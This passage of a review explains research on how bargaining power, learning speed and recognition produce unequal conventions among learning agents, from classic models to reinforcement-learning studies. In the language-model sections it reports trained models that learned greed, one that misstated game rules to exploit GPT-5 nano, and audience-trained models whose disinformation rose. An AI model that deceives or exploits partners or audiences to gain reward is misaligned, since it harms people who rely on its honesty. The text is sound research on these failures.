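where u₁ and u₂ are the players' shares and d₁ and d₂ are their disagreement payoffs. If they are dividing 10 units and neither has anything to fall back on, each gets 5. If player 1 can fall back on 3 and player 2 on nothing, player 1 gets 6.5 and player 2 gets 3.5, because each receives its disagreement payoff plus half of the remaining 7.

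*Power by Association* (LaCroix and O'Connor, 2022) explains two ways a disagreement payoff can give a player power. The player can threaten to make failure worse for the other side, or it can take risks that the other side can't safely take. The paper's models include only this risk-taking, not threats.

### How arbitrary groups become classes

Nash's formula describes players who know each other's positions and reason about them. The learners in *The Emergence of Classes in a Multi-Agent Bargaining Model* (Axtell, Epstein and Young, 2000) do neither. Each agent can demand 30, 50 or 70 per cent of a pie, and both agents get nothing if the bargain fails. An agent remembers what its last few partners demanded, assumes the next partner will behave the same way, and makes the demand that would have earned the most against them. Occasionally it makes a random demand instead.

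When the agents couldn't tell one another apart, the population moved towards one of two states. In one, nearly all of them demanded half the pie. In the other, some demanded 70% and others 30%, and many bargains failed or left part of the pie unused. Agents in this second state earned about a quarter of a pie per bargain, half what an equal split would have earned them.

The equal split has an advantage here because it is the only demand that two identical agents can both make without waste or conflict. O'Connor's *If Evolution Favours Fairness, Why Does Inequality Persist?* explains how visible differences remove this advantage. If agents with stars on their bellies always demand 60 per cent from agents without stars, who always demand 40, every bargain between the two groups succeeds.

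Axtell and colleagues gave half of their agents a dark tag and half a light one. The tags had no effect on ability or payoffs, but agents kept separate memories for each kind of partner. In one run of 100 agents, within 225 periods most dark agents were demanding 70 from light agents, who were demanding 30, while agents with the same tag mostly split equally. This inequality arose by chance. If several light agents happen to meet demanding dark ones early on, they lower their demands, and dark agents who then meet them learn to demand more. Deep-learning agents that start with equal power can also form unequal conventions.

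In the very long run, the model's population will spend most of its time near the equal split if agents have long memories, the population is much larger than the memory length, and random demands are rare. But the time it takes to get there grows exponentially with memory length and population size. Even without tags, ten agents that remembered 13 partners took more than 100,000 periods on average to get from the quarrelsome state to the equal split. Escapes from the class system were too rare for Axtell and colleagues to measure. A population that bargains for a limited time may therefore never reach the equal split.

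### What a better disagreement payoff changes

Unequal power makes this process less a matter of luck. Suppose that agents divide 10 units and can demand only 4 or 6. Demanding 4 always earns 4. Demanding 6 earns 6 from a partner that demands 4, and the disagreement payoff d from a partner that demands 6. If a share p of partners demand 4, demanding 6 is better when

6p + d(1 − p) > 4

which means that

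p > (4 − d) / (6 − d)

| Disagreement payoff | Demanding 6 pays when the share of partners demanding 4 is above |
|---|---|
| 0 | 67% |
| 1 | 60% |
| 2 | 50% |
| 3 | 33% |

Now suppose that the disagreement payoff is 0 for members of group A and 3 for members of group B, and that half of each group starts by demanding 4 and the other half by demanding 6. Demanding 6 earns an A agent 3 on average and a B agent 4.5, while demanding 4 earns either of them 4. A agents therefore do better to demand 4, and B agents do better to demand 6. As more agents make these demands, demanding 6 becomes more profitable for B and less profitable for A, until every B agent gets 6 and every A agent gets 4.

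Agents in group B don't need to plan this or even know that they are stronger. A group B agent would still rather get 4 than let the bargain fail, but it loses less from failure, so it keeps making high demands in conditions where a group A agent would give up.

The weaker group, A, can still get the larger share if the starting mix of demands favours it. If nearly all A agents begin by demanding 6 and nearly all B agents by demanding 4, neither side has a reason to change. If every starting mix is equally likely and both groups move towards their best reply at the same rate, group B ends with the larger share from five-sixths of the starting mixes and group A from one-sixth. With equal disagreement payoffs, each group would get the larger share from half of them.

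Bruner and O'Connor (2016), in *Power, Bargaining, and Collaboration*, studied this kind of advantage in models of academic work, where a senior and a junior researcher must divide the effort and credit for a joint project. They represented the senior researchers' power in three ways:

- Senior researchers lose less if the project fails.
- They have more income or other projects in the background, whatever happens to this one.
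- They can do better by working alone.

In each case, more power made the senior group more likely to reach a favourable convention, or less likely to reach a poor one. O'Connor adds that these advantages can compound, because a group that gets more now can take bigger risks later.

### Power by association

Members of real groups differ in power, and a rich member of a poor group may have more to fall back on than most of the people they bargain with. LaCroix and O'Connor modeled this by dividing ten agents into two groups of five and raising one agent's disagreement payoff, which is what it receives if bargaining fails. Agents could demand 4, 5 or 6. The higher that agent's disagreement payoff, the more often its whole group ended up demanding 6.

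The other four members of B gained because A agents generalised from the powerful member to the whole group. An A agent that has met the powerful B agent remembers only that someone in B demanded a lot, so it becomes more cautious with everyone in B. Ordinary B agents learn to demand more in response to this caution.

LaCroix and O'Connor use a two-player example to show the powerful agent's own part in this. Player 1 remembers player 2 demanding 5 once and 6 three times. If player 1's disagreement payoff is 0, demanding 4 would have earned it a total of 16 over those four rounds, demanding 5 would have earned 5, and demanding 6 nothing. So it demands 4, and player 2 keeps demanding 6 forever. If player 1's disagreement payoff is 4, the totals are 16, 17 and 16, so it demands 5. Once it remembers only demands of 6, all three choices look equally good and it picks one at random. A few high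 demands from player 1 can then make player 2 back down, which reverses the convention.

This depends on agents treating members of a group alike, at least at first. In one version of the model, agents remembered each partner separately and used their experience of the partner's group only until they knew that partner well. Ordinary members of the powerful agents' group still benefited. In larger populations, they did almost as well as the powerful agents, until the powerful agents' disagreement payoff became so high that they would never demand 4.

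In another version, 40 agents met at random for a while and then stayed with one partner permanently. When they paired off immediately, only the powerful agents gained. After 100 rounds of random meetings, with the powerful agents' disagreement payoff at 4.5, 90 per cent of the powerful agents and 31 per cent of the ordinary members of their group ended up demanding 6. The figure for ordinary members was about twice as high as when all agents had equal power.

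The visibility of powerful agents mattered as well as their number. When both groups had four powerful members but group B's appeared more often in other agents' memories, group B gained the advantage. Power by association can also work in reverse, since a powerful agent in a disadvantaged group usually gets the low share like everyone else in the group. In large populations with long memories, however, a single very powerful agent sometimes kept demanding more while the rest of its group demanded 4.

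### When it pays to learn slowly

Two groups with the same disagreement payoffs can still end up unequal if one adapts faster. Biologists call this the Red Queen effect when the faster side gains and the Red King effect when the slower side does. *The Cultural Red King Effect* (O'Connor, 2017) explains the slower side's advantage with the economist Thomas Schelling's example of two drivers heading towards each other. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to.

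The 4-or-6 game shows when adapting slowly helps a group. Suppose both groups have a disagreement payoff of 0 and half of each group starts by demanding 4. Demanding 4 is the better choice for everyone at first, so more members of both groups begin to do it. If one group adapts three times as fast, two-thirds of its members are demanding 4 when only about 56 per cent of the slower group are. At that point, the slower group does better by demanding 6, while the faster group still does better by demanding 4.

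If both groups have a disagreement payoff of 3, the same difference in speed has the opposite effect. Demanding 6 is now better at the start, so the faster group learns to do so first and the slower group has to yield. Learning fast is therefore a disadvantage when the disagreement payoff is low and an advantage when it is high. Amadae and Watts (2022), in *Red Queen and Red King Effects in cultural agent-based modeling*, similarly found that majorities, which learn about minorities more slowly than minorities learn about them, gain in high-conflict versions of the hawk-dove game.

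Members of a majority learn to bargain with a minority more slowly because they meet its members less often. If 90 men and 10 women pair up at random, a woman's partner is a man about nine times in ten, while a man's partner is a woman about one time in ten. Women therefore gain experience of bargaining with men much faster than men gain experience of bargaining with women. Bruner, in *Minority (dis)advantage in population games*, showed that this difference alone can leave a minority with less, without any prejudice or difference in ability.

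In O'Connor's simulations, which group did better depended on which demands were possible. When the low demand was 3, 4 or 4.5 out of 10, the larger group tended to get more. When it was 1 or 2, the smaller group had a slight advantage, though the equal split was the most common outcome. The difference comes from which demands earn more at the start. If the choices are 4, 5 and 6, and partners make each demand equally often, demanding 4 earns 4 on average and demanding 6 earns 2, so fast learners come to demand 4. If the choices are 2, 5 and 8, demanding 2 earns 2 and demanding 8 earns about 2.7, so fast learners are more likely to come to demand 8.

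Other assumptions mostly favoured the majority. With nine possible demands, the minority had a small advantage, but this reversed when agents disliked risk, because low demands are safe. O'Connor cites evidence that people with fewer assets are more averse to risk, which would further disadvantage a minority that is already poor. Initial suspicion of the other group also favoured the majority. With nine-tenths of agents in the majority and a low demand of 3, making agents more likely to begin with a high demand raised the majority's chance of getting the larger share from 20 per cent to about 85 per cent.

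*On the emergence of minority disadvantage* tested the idea on people, using the same demands of 4 and 6 and a payoff of 0 if both demanded 6. Each of the 14 sessions had six participants in one group and two in another, and participants were not told that there were groups. Each participant bargained only with members of the other group, for real money, over 100 rounds. The two groups began by demanding 4 about equally often. In the last 20 rounds, the minority demanded 4 69 per cent of the time and the majority 50 per cent. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.04), but 14 sessions is a small sample, and the minority ended up demanding 4 more often than the majority in only nine of them.

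### When the equal split survives

If agents cannot demand 5, every convention is unequal. When everyone already demands 5, a powerful agent that demands 6 gets only its disagreement payoff, so it does better to keep demanding 5 unless that payoff is above 5. An equal convention can therefore survive even if a large difference in power develops later.

Unequal conventions can last after the difference in power is removed. Suppose group B already gets 6 and group A gets 4. Taking away the higher payoff B receives when bargaining fails changes nothing at first. A agents still expect their partners to demand 6, and B agents still expect theirs to demand 4, so no agent gains by changing its own demand. Giving both sides equal power at the end of training may therefore be much less effective than doing so at the beginning.

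Occasional random demands can eventually undo either convention. LaCroix and O'Connor describe a proof by the economist Peyton Young that, when such demands are very rare, populations of this kind spend most of their time at the division given by Nash's formula. With only a few possible demands, that formula can favour the equal split despite unequal power. Suppose that the choices are L, 5 and 10 − L, and that only the stronger side has a disagreement payoff, d. Nash's product is larger for the equal split than for giving the stronger side 10 − L when

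5(5 − d) > L(10 − L − d)

which simplifies to d < 5 − L. If the choices are 4, 5 and 6, the equal split wins only while the stronger side's disagreement payoff is below 1. If they are 3, 5 and 7, it wins up to 2. A designer who allows finer demands lets smaller differences in power affect the outcome.

Young's result also depends on how agents make mistakes. *Positive feedback in coordination games* (2017) analyses agents that follow a logit rule, under which they are less likely to make a mistake the more payoff they would lose by it. One version of this rule leads the population to a division different from Nash's.

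Whether some kinds of power matter depends on how agents learn. Adding the same background income to every payoff doesn't change which demand is best, so it has no effect on an agent that chooses the best reply to its memories. It can matter when agents copy successful members of their group, probably because the extra income makes the difference between a good and a bad bargain relatively smaller, so the group changes more slowly. O'Connor notes that the advantage of slow learning disappears in one standard model, in which agents switch to the best reply at a rate that doesn't depend on how much they would gain.

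People seem to use their power less than the models predict. In *The effects of bargaining institution and the 50–50 norm*, Anbarci and Feltovich (2017) had participants earn their disagreement payoffs. About a quarter of the time, one participant's disagreement payoff was more than half the amount they were dividing, so an equal split would have left that participant worse off than no agreement. Demands still responded less to bargaining position than theory predicts. People bring norms from elsewhere to an experiment, which the agents in these models don't have.

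### Inequality without a motive to exploit

Exploitation can arise in these models even though the learners have no preference about what their partners get, and strong and weak agents choose their demands by the same rule. If a demand of 5 is available, an A agent that gets 4 would be better off under an equal split, but it gets nothing if it alone refuses to yield.

The stronger agents have learned what to expect from their partners, and they stop making high demands once their memories reflect a change in their partners' behavior. For example, a B agent might remember ten partners who all demanded 4, then move to a new population where everyone demands 6. With its disagreement payoff of 3, it will begin to yield after seven failed bargains. If it also loses its advantage and has a disagreement payoff of 0, it will yield after four.

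If an experimenter switched learning off before the move, the same agent would demand 6 forever. It would be acting on an outdated belief about its partners, but it would look as though training under unequal power had made it greedy. Testing agents with learning off shows what they do on arrival, and letting them learn for a few more rounds helps to show why they do it.

### When learners disagree about what is fair

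Some learning algorithms are meant to produce cooperation, but their agents can still fail with partners that have learned a different fair outcome. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, demonstrate this with a game in which two players want to attend the same concert:

| | Player 2 chooses Bach | Player 2 chooses Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
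| Player 1 chooses Bach | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Player 1 chooses Stravinsky | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

If both players choose Bach, they get the highest total payoff, 5. Both choosing Stravinsky is best for whichever player gets less. Letting a coin toss that both can see decide between the two gives them 3 and 1.5 on average, which maximises the product of their payoffs. Each choice follows from a reasonable principle, but if the players follow different principles, they may both get nothing.

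Stastny and colleagues trained pairs of agents with two kinds of algorithm. One, called LOLA, accounts for how an agent's actions will affect what its partner learns. The other, a form of tit-for-tat, aims for the best outcome under a chosen principle of fairness and punishes partners that depart from it. The researchers then paired agents from different training runs. These new pairs usually cooperated in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and a coin-collecting game, which have one obvious way to cooperate. In the concert game and an unequal version of the coin game, they did somewhat worse when both agents had learned the same principle and much worse when they had learned different ones. In the coin game, the tit-for-tat agents sometimes mistook a partner's different idea of fairness for cheating and punished it.

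To reduce these failures, the researchers gave each agent a set of acceptable principles instead of one. If an agent notices that its partner is following a different principle, it picks again from its set before considering punishment. In the concert game, coordination failed only when the two agents' sets had no principle in common.

But flexible agents are easier to take advantage of. If player 1 accepts either concert and player 2 insists on Stravinsky, player 1 gets a payoff of 2 when it might have had 4. Stastny and colleagues regard this as a basic trade-off, since whatever makes an agent better at settling disagreements also gives its partner a reason to be stubborn. Player 2's disagreement payoff is no better than player 1's, and it gains only because player 1 adapts and it does not. An agent that knows its partner is learning can use the same advantage deliberately, and in the extreme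 case extort its partner.

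## Rank and greed among agents trained with equal power

Several teams have trained agents that have the same actions, strength and learning rule. These agents often ended up with ranks, unequal shares or a habit of demanding everything. A researcher who finds exploitation among agents with unequal power therefore can't assume that the difference in power caused it.

### Aggression under scarcity

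Leibo and colleagues trained pairs of agents in Gathering, an earlier and simpler apple game. Each apple was worth 1 point and grew back after a set time. The beam worked much as in the later game, but removing a rival took two hits.

The researchers varied how fast apples grew back and how long an agent stayed out of the game after being hit. Agents learned to fire more when apples were scarce and hits removed agents for longer. When apples grew back faster than one agent could pick them, agents had no reason to attack and didn't learn to. These differences appeared early in training, and when an agent's rate of fire changed later, it almost always rose.

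Leibo and colleagues then took mild agents trained where apples were plentiful and aggressive agents trained where they were scarce, and had them play each other. Most of the settings that posed a social dilemma were Prisoner's Dilemmas, in which an aggressive agent did better than a mild one against either kind of partner. It soon had the apples to itself when its partner was mild. Two aggressive agents kept removing each other, so each got some time alone with the apples, which an agent that never fired did not get. Agents with equal power therefore had a defensive reason to attack as well as a greedy one.

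Agents with larger neural networks fired more in Gathering, where aiming at a moving rival is harder than picking apples. In a second game, Wolfpack, two agents hunt the same prey and get a larger reward if both are nearby when one catches it. Larger networks made agents hunt together more often in this game, because coordinating was the harder skill. More capable agents were better at learning whichever difficult behaviour was rewarded, but they were not greedier in general.

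Perolat and colleagues showed how equal agents can end up with unequal incomes. In this part of their study, every agent had a working beam, and walls divided the map into regions. A region with one entrance is much easier to guard than one with several, and incomes were more unequal where guarding was easier. Where guarding was easy, the first agent to learn to keep the others out took most of the rewards for a long time. On one map, whose regions had different densities of apples, the others never caught up. Learning first gave no such advantage where guarding was hard.

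The agents in this experiment were equal only at the start. The map let whichever agent learned first hold a region with one entrance, which is a form of power. Van Schaik's explanation for steep hierarchies among monkeys also depends on food that one animal can guard.

### Ranks from a game of Chicken

Rachum and colleagues removed the map, the apples and the beam. Their six agents play the harsher version of Chicken described earlier. If only one agent presses, it gets 5 and its partner gets −2. If both yield, each gets 0, and if both press, each gets −10. In each episode the game pairs the agents at random, and each pair plays one round. An agent sees only its partner's number. Each agent has its own neural network, which a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm updates after every 512 episodes. The agents learn when to press from their rewards alone, whereas DomWorld, the model of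 macaque ranks, has built-in rules about when to attack.

The payoffs make equality between two agents unstable. Pressing is the better choice when

5p − 10(1 − p) > −2(1 − p)

where p is the probability that the partner yields. This means that p must be above 8/13, or about 62 per cent. If both agents press half the time at first, pressing earns −2.5 on average and yielding −1, so both learn to yield more. As they approach 62 per cent, small differences start to grow. The agent that presses slightly more gives its partner a reason to yield, and the partner's yielding gives it a reason to press even more.

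Rachum and colleagues trained 300 populations, and each settled into a dominance hierarchy. In the sample populations they examined closely, every pair had one agent that pressed and one that yielded. They counted 248 different hierarchies, and the most common appeared in only three populations. Only 17 of the 248 contained a cycle, in which A dominates B, B dominates C and C dominates A.

Chance seems to have determined which agent ranked highest. Six agents can form 720 different rank orders without cycles. If about 283 populations each drew one of these at random, they would produce about 234 different orders on average, and the researchers found 231.

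Populations without cycles, however, were more common than chance would predict. If each of the 15 pairs had settled its relationship by an independent coin toss, only about 2 per cent of populations would have had no cycles. A likely reason is that each agent uses one network for all its partners, so learning to press against one partner makes it more likely to press against others. Biologists call a similar pattern in animals the winner effect.

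An agent's average payoff depends on how many of the other five it dominates:

| Partners dominated | Average payoff per round |
|---|---|
| 5 | 5.0 |
| 4 | 3.6 |
| 3 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 0.8 |
| 1 | −0.6 |
| 0 | −2.0 |

The two lowest agents would do better if everyone always yielded, which would give each agent 0. Taking turns, one of the most obvious fair norms, would be better still, but the experiment rules it out because the agents see only their partner's number and have no record of the last round.

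The agents could still have reached a fairly equal arrangement in which each dominated two or three of the others. Every agent would then get 0.8 or 2.2, and the group would earn exactly as much as it does under a strict rank order. Such an arrangement requires cycles of dominance, which the populations rarely produced. Under a strict rank order, the lowest agent gets −2 when it could have had at least 0.8. It can't improve its position alone, because it loses another 8 points if it presses against a partner that always presses. This meets the definition of exploitation, although all six agents began with the same power.

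Rachum and colleagues also compared their agents with captive male mice, and in both groups cycles were least likely to include the top and bottom ranks. This is weak evidence that the two kinds of hierarchy form in the same way, because the researchers chose the learning rate that made the agents most like the mice. In preliminary tests with faster learning, hierarchies were unstable, and agents held a rank for some time before moving to another.

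### Recognition and inherited rank

To test whether ranks depend on agents recognising one another, Rachum and colleagues sometimes replaced the number identifying an agent's partner with a random one. They varied how often agents saw the right number, from 0 to 100 per cent of the time in steps of 10, and trained ten populations at each step. The less reliably agents recognised their partners, the smaller the difference in aggressiveness within pairs. Because the researchers changed only recognition, this is good evidence that recognition helps cause the ranks.

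They also tested whether a hierarchy can outlive most of its members. They grouped some agents from a trained population with untrained newcomers that carried the missing agents' numbers, then trained the newcomers. They repeated this 30 times for each of ten populations and each number of experienced agents from zero to four. With two experienced agents and four newcomers, the newcomers' relationships with one another matched those of the agents they had replaced in a median of 80 per cent of pairs, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance.

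The experienced agents take no part when two newcomers meet, but they treat each newcomer according to its number. Both yield to a newcomer that has taken the top agent's number, so it learns to press. They always press against one with the bottom agent's number, so it learns to yield. If the newcomers carry these habits into their games with one another, they will reproduce much of the old order.

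A simple calculation supports this explanation. Suppose that newcomers are ranked by how many experienced agents yield to them, with ties broken at random. With two randomly chosen experienced agents, half of the pairs of newcomers have an experienced agent ranked between them and will be ordered correctly. Half of the remaining pairs will be ordered correctly by chance. The expected match is therefore 75 per cent, close to what Rachum and colleagues found.

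So the newcomers inherit ranks from agents they never met, much as a young female macaque comes to rank just below her mother because of how others treat her. The result also shows that the experienced agents keep their behaviour in a new group, but that behaviour is tied to their partners' numbers. An agent that keeps pressing against whoever carries number 3 might behave quite differently with partners whose numbers it had never seen.

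### Norms that suit the majority

Agents can also reach unequal norms without threatening one another. Köster, McKee and colleagues (2020), in *Model-free conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning with heterogeneous preferences*, put 24 agents in a field of berries of five colours. An agent gets 2 points for a berry of its favourite colour and 1 for any other. Berries ripen faster when more of them share a colour, and any agent can change the colour of an unripe one. Everyone gains if they agree on a colour, but those who like that colour gain most. The agents formed such conventions, and some worked to spread a colour they liked less. The rewards were unequal, but this was not clearly exploitation, since agents with other tastes still did better than they would have with no convention.

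*Unequal Norms Emerge Under Coordination Uncertainty in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Tang, Gelpí and Cunningham, 2023) describes a norm that leaves a minority worse off. Its agents chop wood, mine stone, build houses, and sell wood or stone to a market. The market is also a learning agent, and it must guess what each seller has brought. If it guesses wrong, there is no sale. Each seller carries one code that identifies it and another that identifies its group. Most specialists in the Wood group are choppers and a minority are miners, while the Stone group has the reverse. Specialists succeed at their own task 95 per cent of the time and at the other about 15 per cent.

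Half of the 900 simulations had a market that guessed at random, and half had one that learned to predict. With random guesses, the share of time minority agents spent on work they were skilled at was 51 percentage points higher than the share they spent on work they were not skilled at. With a predicting market, it was 6 points lower. The average reward across both groups was higher with the predicting market, but the minority earned less.

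Leaving houses aside, a miner does better by switching to chopping wood, its unskilled work, only when the market expects stone from it less than about 8 per cent of the time. A miner needs about two turns to get two stones, the amount in one sale, but about 13 to get two pieces of wood. Even if the market expects wood from the miner nine times out of ten, mining earns a sale about every 12 turns, while chopping earns one about every 14. The design may have made such strong expectations more likely, because all the miners in a group shared one neural network. They therefore changed their behaviour together, and no miner could build a reputation of its own.

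A larger study, *Social coordination perpetuates stereotypic expectations and behaviors across generations* (Gelpí, Tang and colleagues, 2024), tested whether the market was simply unable to tell individuals apart. When agents were first given codes unrelated to their skills, the market learned each agent's skill and predicted skilled behaviour 95 per cent of the time. When part of the code identified a group in which half the members had the same skill, the market learned the group's typical behaviour first. Minority agents began to adapt to that expectation before the market had learned their skills, and so confirmed it. In populations of 30, the market still mostly expected minority agents to follow their own skills, but in populations of 600 it almost always expected them to follow the group.

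Gelpí and colleagues then replaced the agents a fifth at a time with newcomers whose skills were unrelated to their group. The newcomers still learned to bring what the market expected, and the stereotype grew stronger as the real difference disappeared. After replacing all the agents, the researchers replaced the market too, and the new market learned the same expectations from the agents' behaviour. By then the agents' average reward was well below its level before the replacements.

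The two studies used different baselines, which may be why they seem to disagree about whether such a norm benefits the group. Tang and colleagues compared a market whose agents made predictions with one whose agents guessed at random, and almost any prediction is better than a random guess. Gelpí and colleagues could compare it with a market whose agents knew individuals, and the average reward was slightly lower under the group norm, even before any replacements.

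People behaved in much the same way when 447 of them played a minority seller or the market against recorded agents. Sellers increasingly brought goods they were bad at producing when the market expected those goods. Participants' scores on questionnaires about social dominance and justifying the existing order were not meaningfully related to how much they stereotyped.

Nobody in these markets could take anything by force, and no seller gained by pushing a miner into chopping. The market did have one kind of power, since it could make a sale fail, but the same reward rule applied to everyone. The inequality arose because the learners adapted to one another while they still knew more about groups than about individuals. Rachum and colleagues found that recognition had the opposite effect in Chicken, where knowing individuals allows ranks to form. Better recognition may therefore reduce one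 kind of inequality and increase another.

### Language models that learn to take everything

The agents described so far began training with no habits at all. Language models have already learned from human writing and from training in good conduct, so they might keep cooperating where blank networks do not. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, trained small models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families by self-play in three games:

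- A repeated Prisoner's Dilemma pays 3 each for cooperation and 1 each for defection, and 5 to a lone defector whose partner gets 0. The instructions call the choices A and B, so that models are less likely to recognise the game.
- In Split No-Comm, two players divide hats, books and balls. Each item is worth 1 or 10 to a player, both know the values, and each says how many it wants.
- In Trust-and-Split, the players divide ten coins. Each holds a private hand of rock, paper or scissors, and the winning hand makes coins worth more to its holder. Players exchange messages before they make their demands.

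If the demands in either of the splitting games add up to more than there is, the players share in proportion to what they asked for. Suppose that ten hats are worth 10 each to one player and 1 each to the other, and that either player is equally likely to be the one who values them more. A sharing player asks for all ten when it values them more and for none otherwise. A greedy player always asks for all ten. The first player's average points are then:

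| | Partner shares | Partner is greedy |
|---|---|---|
| Player shares | 50 | 25 |
| Player is greedy | 52.5 | 27.5 |

Greed raises a player's score by only 2.5 points, whatever the partner does, and lowers the partner's by 25. An algorithm that optimizes only a player's own reward will still move towards greed.

Piche and colleagues found that ordinary reinforcement learning produced greedy agents in all three games and in every model family. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the models' payoffs started above the payoff for mutual defection and then fell towards it. In Split No-Comm, the models learned to ask for the maximum of every item. In Trust-and-Split, they told each other the truth about their hands but still demanded all the coins.

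Two greedy copies get equal shares, so self-play made the models greedy without giving either side an advantage. To test the same training against a more cooperative partner, the researchers trained a model against opponents that did not learn. One was GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model with public weights, set to reason only briefly, and the learner came to exploit it. In a single run against GPT-5 nano, a small closed model from OpenAI, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model began to pull ahead after about 150 training steps, and the gap kept growing. The Qwen model sometimes misstated which hand beat which, claimed the higher value for itself and proposed a matching split, which GPT-5 nano accepted.

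The agents in these last two experiments had unequal power, because the learner could adjust to its opponent over thousands of games, while the opponent could not adjust between games. The experiments show that a cooperative model with fixed behaviour is easy to exploit, and that even a much smaller model can learn to do it.

### A learning rule that rewards reciprocity

Piche and colleagues then changed the learning rule and left the games alone. Their ordinary method, multi-agent GRPO, plays a group of games with the same random events, such as the same hands. For each turn, it calculates an advantage: the rewards an agent went on to collect, with later ones counting for less, minus the average in the other games of the group. The update makes the agent's action on turn t more likely if the following weight is positive and less likely if it is negative:

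Ordinary weight: A₁(t)

Here A₁ is the agent's own advantage. The method they adapted, Advantage Alignment, adds a second term:

New weight: A₁(t) + βγ · A₂(t) · Σ γ^(t−k) A₁(k)

The sum runs over all earlier turns k. A₂ is the partner's advantage, γ is a number just below 1 that makes older turns count for less, and β sets the strength of the added term. The added term reinforces actions that help the partner if the agent has recently done well (a positive sum), and actions that hurt the partner if it has done badly (a negative sum).

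For example, suppose β is 1 and γ is 0.9, as in Split No-Comm, and a generous offer leaves the agent 1 worse off (A₁ = −1) and its partner 1 better off (A₂ = 1). The ordinary rule gives the offer a weight of −1, which discourages it. If the agent's advantage on the only previous turn was 2, the new term is 0.9 × 1 × (0.9 × 2) = 1.62, so the weight becomes 0.62 and the agent learns to be generous. If its advantage on that turn was −2, the weight becomes −2.62, which discourages the offer more strongly than the ordinary rule does.

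Advantage Alignment is a form of opponent shaping, in which an agent acts to steer how its partner learns. Training requires the rewards of both players, but the finished model's input is only what a player would normally observe. In about half of their training games, agents played earlier versions of themselves. This wasn't enough to produce cooperation, since agents trained with β set to 0 still became greedy.

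In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the new rule produced tit-for-tat, which begins by cooperating and then copies the partner's last move. Against a partner that always defects, tit-for-tat loses only the first round, so it earns 9 points over ten rounds, compared with 10 for constant defection. In Split No-Comm, agents reached about 86 per cent of the points available from full cooperation. They were less forgiving in this game, and one greedy demand from a partner could lead them to respond greedily from then on. In Trust-and-Split, they asked for nearly all the coins when they held the better hand and almost none when they held the worse one.

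Rewarding generosity alone worked less well. Piche and colleagues also trained models to maximise the two players' combined reward in Trust-and-Split. These models got the highest possible score with each other, but greedy models took as much as possible from them. Agents trained with Advantage Alignment cooperated with the generous models and almost always refused to cooperate with the greedy ones. New models trained with the ordinary rule against the Advantage Alignment agents learned to cooperate, because greedy play no longer earned them a higher reward.

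The method isn't fully reliable. In each of the splitting games, two of eight training runs ended in constant greed, and one run in the Prisoner's Dilemma was unstable. The test against new learners used only the six Trust-and-Split agents that had learned to cooperate. The added term also needs careful tuning. If β is too large, agents can increase the term by making their own results worse, since the product of two negative numbers is positive.

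Even so, the comparison shows that equal power does not determine a norm by itself. The same models in the same games became greedy under one rule and mostly cooperative under another. Equal power probably helped the second rule succeed, because reciprocity such as tit-for-tat works only if each player loses something when the other refuses to cooperate.

### Competition for an audience

Some kinds of competition harm people other than the competitors. El and Zou trained language models on whichever of two messages a simulated audience preferred. One method taught the model to imitate the winning message, and a second also taught it to predict the audience's comments. Although the researchers instructed the models to stay truthful, the share of Qwen's social media posts that contained disinformation rose from 1.66 to 4.79 per cent under the second method, while its posts beat the untrained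 model's about 57.5 per cent of the time. Human participants also preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitches to the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons.

Deception and success did not always rise together. Misrepresentation in Qwen's sales pitches rose from 0.91 to 1.43 per cent under the first method, although Qwen's win rate hardly changed. Imitating winners can evidently spread false claims that did little to help them win. Llama's social media posts won more often after training, while the share containing disinformation fell from 7.78 to 5.53 per cent.

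The competitors were equals, but both knew more than their audience, which saw only the messages and not the product description or news article they were based on. The audience couldn't check the claims, so it couldn't effectively refuse them. Equality between competitors therefore gives little protection to a third party weaker than both.

### Equal agents as a baseline

Rank and exploitation can arise even among agents that start with equal power. Rachum and colleagues' agents differed only in their numbers, yet the lowest-ranked earned fewer points than they would have under a fairer arrangement. Unequal power may have more effect on which agents benefit than on whether any do. In Chicken, luck decided which agent reached the top, whereas a lasting advantage in strength or outside options would tend to put the same agent there every time.

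Experiments in which a powerful agent learns to take from weaker ones need a comparison with agents trained among equals. If an armed agent trained among weaker ones takes 80 per cent of the apples in a later test, and agents trained among equals take 70 per cent, the unequal training accounts for only the extra 10 points. Without the second figure, a researcher could mistake the effects of scarcity or an ordinary learning rule for the effects of power.

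## What agents learn when only one side can shape the other

Two agents with the same moves and payoffs can still differ in power if one can steer how the other learns. An agent that anticipates how a naive learner will adapt can act in ways that teach the learner to be generous. The language models that Piche and colleagues trained benefited from being able to learn when their opponents could not, but learning makes an agent vulnerable when its partner can predict how it will adapt.

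### Extortion by a fixed strategy

Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that a player in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma can secure an unfair share of the gains just by fixing the right rule for when to cooperate. The rule needs to remember only the previous round. Whatever the partner does, the two players' long-run average scores then satisfy

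s_X − P = k(s_Y − P)

where s_X is the extortioner's score, s_Y is the partner's, P is the payoff when both defect, and k is the extortion factor. If k is 3, the extortioner gains three times as much over mutual defection as its partner does.

Suppose that a lone defector gets 5 and its partner 0, that both get 3 if they cooperate, and that both get 1 if they defect. One strategy with k = 3 works like this:

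| Previous round | Chance that the extortioner cooperates |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 (85%) |
| Only the extortioner cooperated | 1/2 (50%) |
| Only the partner cooperated | 7/26 (27%) |
| Both defected | 0 |

Against a partner that always cooperates, only the first and third rows matter. The share of rounds in which the extortioner cooperates, c, must satisfy

c = (11/13)c + (7/26)(1 − c)

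so c is 7/11. In every 11 rounds, the extortioner gets 3 seven times and 5 four times, an average of 3.73. Its partner gets 3 seven times and nothing four times, an average of 1.91. Their gains over mutual defection are 2.73 and 0.91, a ratio of three to one.

If the partner always defects, the extortioner soon stops cooperating, and each gets 1. The partner therefore scores nearly twice as much by cooperating, even though the extortioner is exploiting it. Press and Dyson prove that having a longer memory than the extortioner doesn't help the partner.

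There is a limit to what the extortioner can demand, because its partner needs some reason to cooperate:

| Extortion factor k | Extortioner's best score | Partner's score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 3 | 3.73 | 1.91 |
| 5 | 3.94 | 1.59 |
| 10 | 4.13 | 1.31 |
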